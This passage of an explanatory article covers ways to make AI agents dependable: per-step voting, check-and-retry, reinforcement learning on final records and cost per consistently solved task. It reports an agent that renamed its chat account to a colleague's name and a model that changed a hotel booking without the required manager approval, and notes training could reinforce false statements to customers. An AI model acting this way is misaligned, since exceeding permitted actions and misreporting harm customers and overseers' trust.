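Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, a call to the small model GPT-4.1-mini without tools. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move. The agent replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next agent, so no agent had to read a long history.

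For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If only two answers compete and each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

pᵛ / (pᵛ + (1 − p)ᵛ)

where v is the required lead. This raises the odds of being right to the power v. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per vote, which is roughly what the researchers observed, an agent without voting would have practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance, and a lead of three a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would cost only slightly more per move.

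Voting works here because each vote covers a single move. If each vote covered a sequence of 1,000 moves, with a 1% error rate per move, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be completely correct. Votes would hardly ever match, so reaching agreement would take an enormous number of attempts.

The software also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model got stuck in circular reasoning. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, since they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Without this filter, there were many more such moves than the one or two expected by chance.

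The system made every move correctly. A few moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the votes are less likely to share the same error. The shop could reword each customer's request in the same way, which would also make the answer depend less on how the customer phrased it.

The experiment is strong evidence that voting can suppress small, mostly independent errors, but the puzzle suits voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and a short description of the disks gave the next agent everything it needed. A few lines of ordinary code could also solve the puzzle. The error rate per move stayed steady as the number of disks changed, but this only shows that it holds across sizes of the same puzzle.

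Moving the shop's ten years of order records to new software has none of these advantages. Someone has to work out the steps, and a decision about what an old database field means can affect thousands of records. If most votes favour the wrong meaning, the agents will apply it consistently to all of them. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and they mainly tested carrying one out. They also ran promising early experiments in which agents divided up large multiplications themselves, but whether important real tasks can be divided this finely is still unknown.

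### Checking results and trying again

Instead of counting votes, the shop could have a checker inspect each proposed decision and make the agent try again if the checker rejects it. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct decisions and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until one passes. The final decision is then correct with probability

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.20(1 − p))

An agent can retry a request until a checker accepts its result. If the checker accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of incorrect ones, an accepted result has a 92% chance of being correct when the agent gets the request right 70% of the time, and a 76% chance when the agent gets it right 40% of the time. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a result is correct by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Unlike voting, checking can therefore help with requests that the agent usually gets wrong, but it can't help with those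 the agent never gets right.

The table applies each method to the mixed agent, assuming that runs and checks are independent.

| Method | pass@1 | pass^5 | Average runs per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 60% | 30% | 1 |
| Deterministic inference | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Majority of five runs | 58% | 48% | 5 |
| Check and retry | 82% | 51% | 1.7, plus the checks |

The checker's mistakes limit how much retrying helps. If it accepts wrong decisions as readily as correct ones, retrying achieves nothing. This can happen on particular requests even when the checker is good on average. For example, a checker that, like the agent, counts the thirty days from the order date will approve the refusals it should catch. Using the same model as both agent and checker makes shared mistakes more likely.

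Failed runs can also pass a weak check. Suppose a checker accepted every successful ThinkingBox run, plus the two thirds of failed runs that changed a record and ended without any sign of an error. Of the runs it accepted, 44% would be correct, compared with 34% of all runs. Comparing the final records with the correct ones works far better, but a shop doesn't have the correct records for a new request.

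Checks that a model writes for itself may not add much. On HumanEval+, Li and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter and asked them to test their programs before answering. Average success rates changed by −1.0 to +1.7 points. GPT-5.4 used the interpreter in every run, and the number of tasks it solved in every run rose by five, out of 164. For Claude Opus 5, that number fell by two. The models had little room to improve on these tasks, and a model that misunderstands a task may write tests that fit the misunderstanding.

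To see whether agents use the evidence they already have, Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures leave out errors that agents caught in successful runs, so they don't show how often checking works. They do suggest that an independent checker that reads the unused evidence could catch many failures.

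Restarting an agent is not always safe or useful. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy the agent would have followed again after a restart. In another case that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question over the company chat. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A restart would not have changed the account's name back. A restarted agent can also repeat a payment. Ordinary software often prevents this by recognising a repeated request, but an agent may write the request differently the second time.

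### Training on final results

Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Microsoft trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B this way, rewarding a run only if it passed all of ThinkingBox's checks of the final records.

In each of 50 training steps, the model made eight attempts at each of 18 tasks. The training method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that do better than the others at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Li and colleagues therefore chose 187 tasks on which they estimated that the untrained model succeeded between 8% and 90% of the time.

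In one example from the test in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletarì, 2026), a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs. After training, it did not change the booking or its payments in any of the 20 runs.

| Result on 507 tasks, 20 runs each | Before training | After training |
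|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved in some runs only | 415 | 339 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026) reports that after training, the number of tasks the model solved every time almost tripled, while the number it solved at least once fell slightly. Training therefore mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do. A modest rise in a task's success rate can greatly improve consistency. For example, going from 90% to 99% raises the chance of 20 successes in a row from 12% to 82%.

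Microsoft rewarded each run separately. A developer could instead target consistency directly by rewarding the model only when all eight runs of a task succeed, but this would favour tasks the model already handles well. Raising a success rate from 90% to 91% increases the chance of eight successes by 4 percentage points, but raising it from 50% to 51% increases that chance by less than 0.1 percentage points. A model with a 50% success rate on a task would earn the reward in only one of every 256 groups of eight runs, on average.

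The gain extended beyond the training tasks. None of the 507 test tasks was in the training set, and different models played the customer in training and testing. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in each of the five business areas. But the training and test tasks covered the same kinds of work. PyTorchKR notes that Microsoft and Hugging Face's announcement described the test as different in kind from the training, but the code's documentation did not. The simulated customers were always cooperative, and the comparison did not include deliberate changes to tools or data formats.

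Rewarding an agent for correct records also can't fix errors that don't appear in the records. Most ThinkingBox tasks don't check what the agent tells the customer, so training on their checks wouldn't fix false statements and might reinforce them.

Other projects provide better evidence of transfer to new settings but less evidence about consistency. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 training tasks in which the database itself rejects any action that breaks the rules. Many of the tasks start close to a limit, where a small mistake matters. The researchers first trained a model on correct trajectories and then rewarded it for reaching the right final records. The model's success rate on τ²-bench, which other researchers designed, rose from 40.7% to 79.5%.

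In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), training in a simulated business raised the success rate of the model GLM 4.6 by 11.4 points on new tasks from the same environment. The gains on three outside tests were smaller, at 4.5 to 7.4 points, so part of the improvement apparently depended on features of the training environment. The outside gains were measured in single-run success, so they can't show whether the agents also became more consistent.

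Training has practical limits too. Surge AI found that its base model failed most of its training tasks even with several attempts, so reinforcement learning had too few successes to reward, and the company first had to train the model on examples. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also asks how much of the reported gains from such training would remain in carefully matched tests. Microsoft's comparison is better matched than many, because the model attempted the same tasks 20 times each before and after training.

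### The cost of dependable runs

An agent whose individual runs are cheap can still be expensive if few of its successes are repeatable. Li and colleagues estimated the total cost of each model's ThinkingBox runs, including failures, then divided it by the number of successful runs and, separately, by the number of tasks the model solved in all 20 runs.

| Model | Cost per successful run | Cost per task solved in all 20 runs |
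|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | $0.13 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $0.14 | $33.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | $0.18 | $24.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.29 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.48 | $13.30 |

GPT-6 Astra costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 per success, but only 10% more per task solved every time. Kimi-K2.6 is among the cheapest models per success, but it is the most expensive in the table per task solved every time. The last column is the cost of a whole round of testing divided by the number of tasks solved every time, so it isn't what a company would pay to do one of those tasks again. The estimates use prices from September 2026 and leave out the cost of running the simulated customer and the damage that failures cause.

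If the trained Qwen3.8-27B uses about as much text per run as it did before training, the cost for each task it solves every time falls from $24.36 to about $8.65. This excludes the cost of training, which ran on 24 Nvidia H100 processors.
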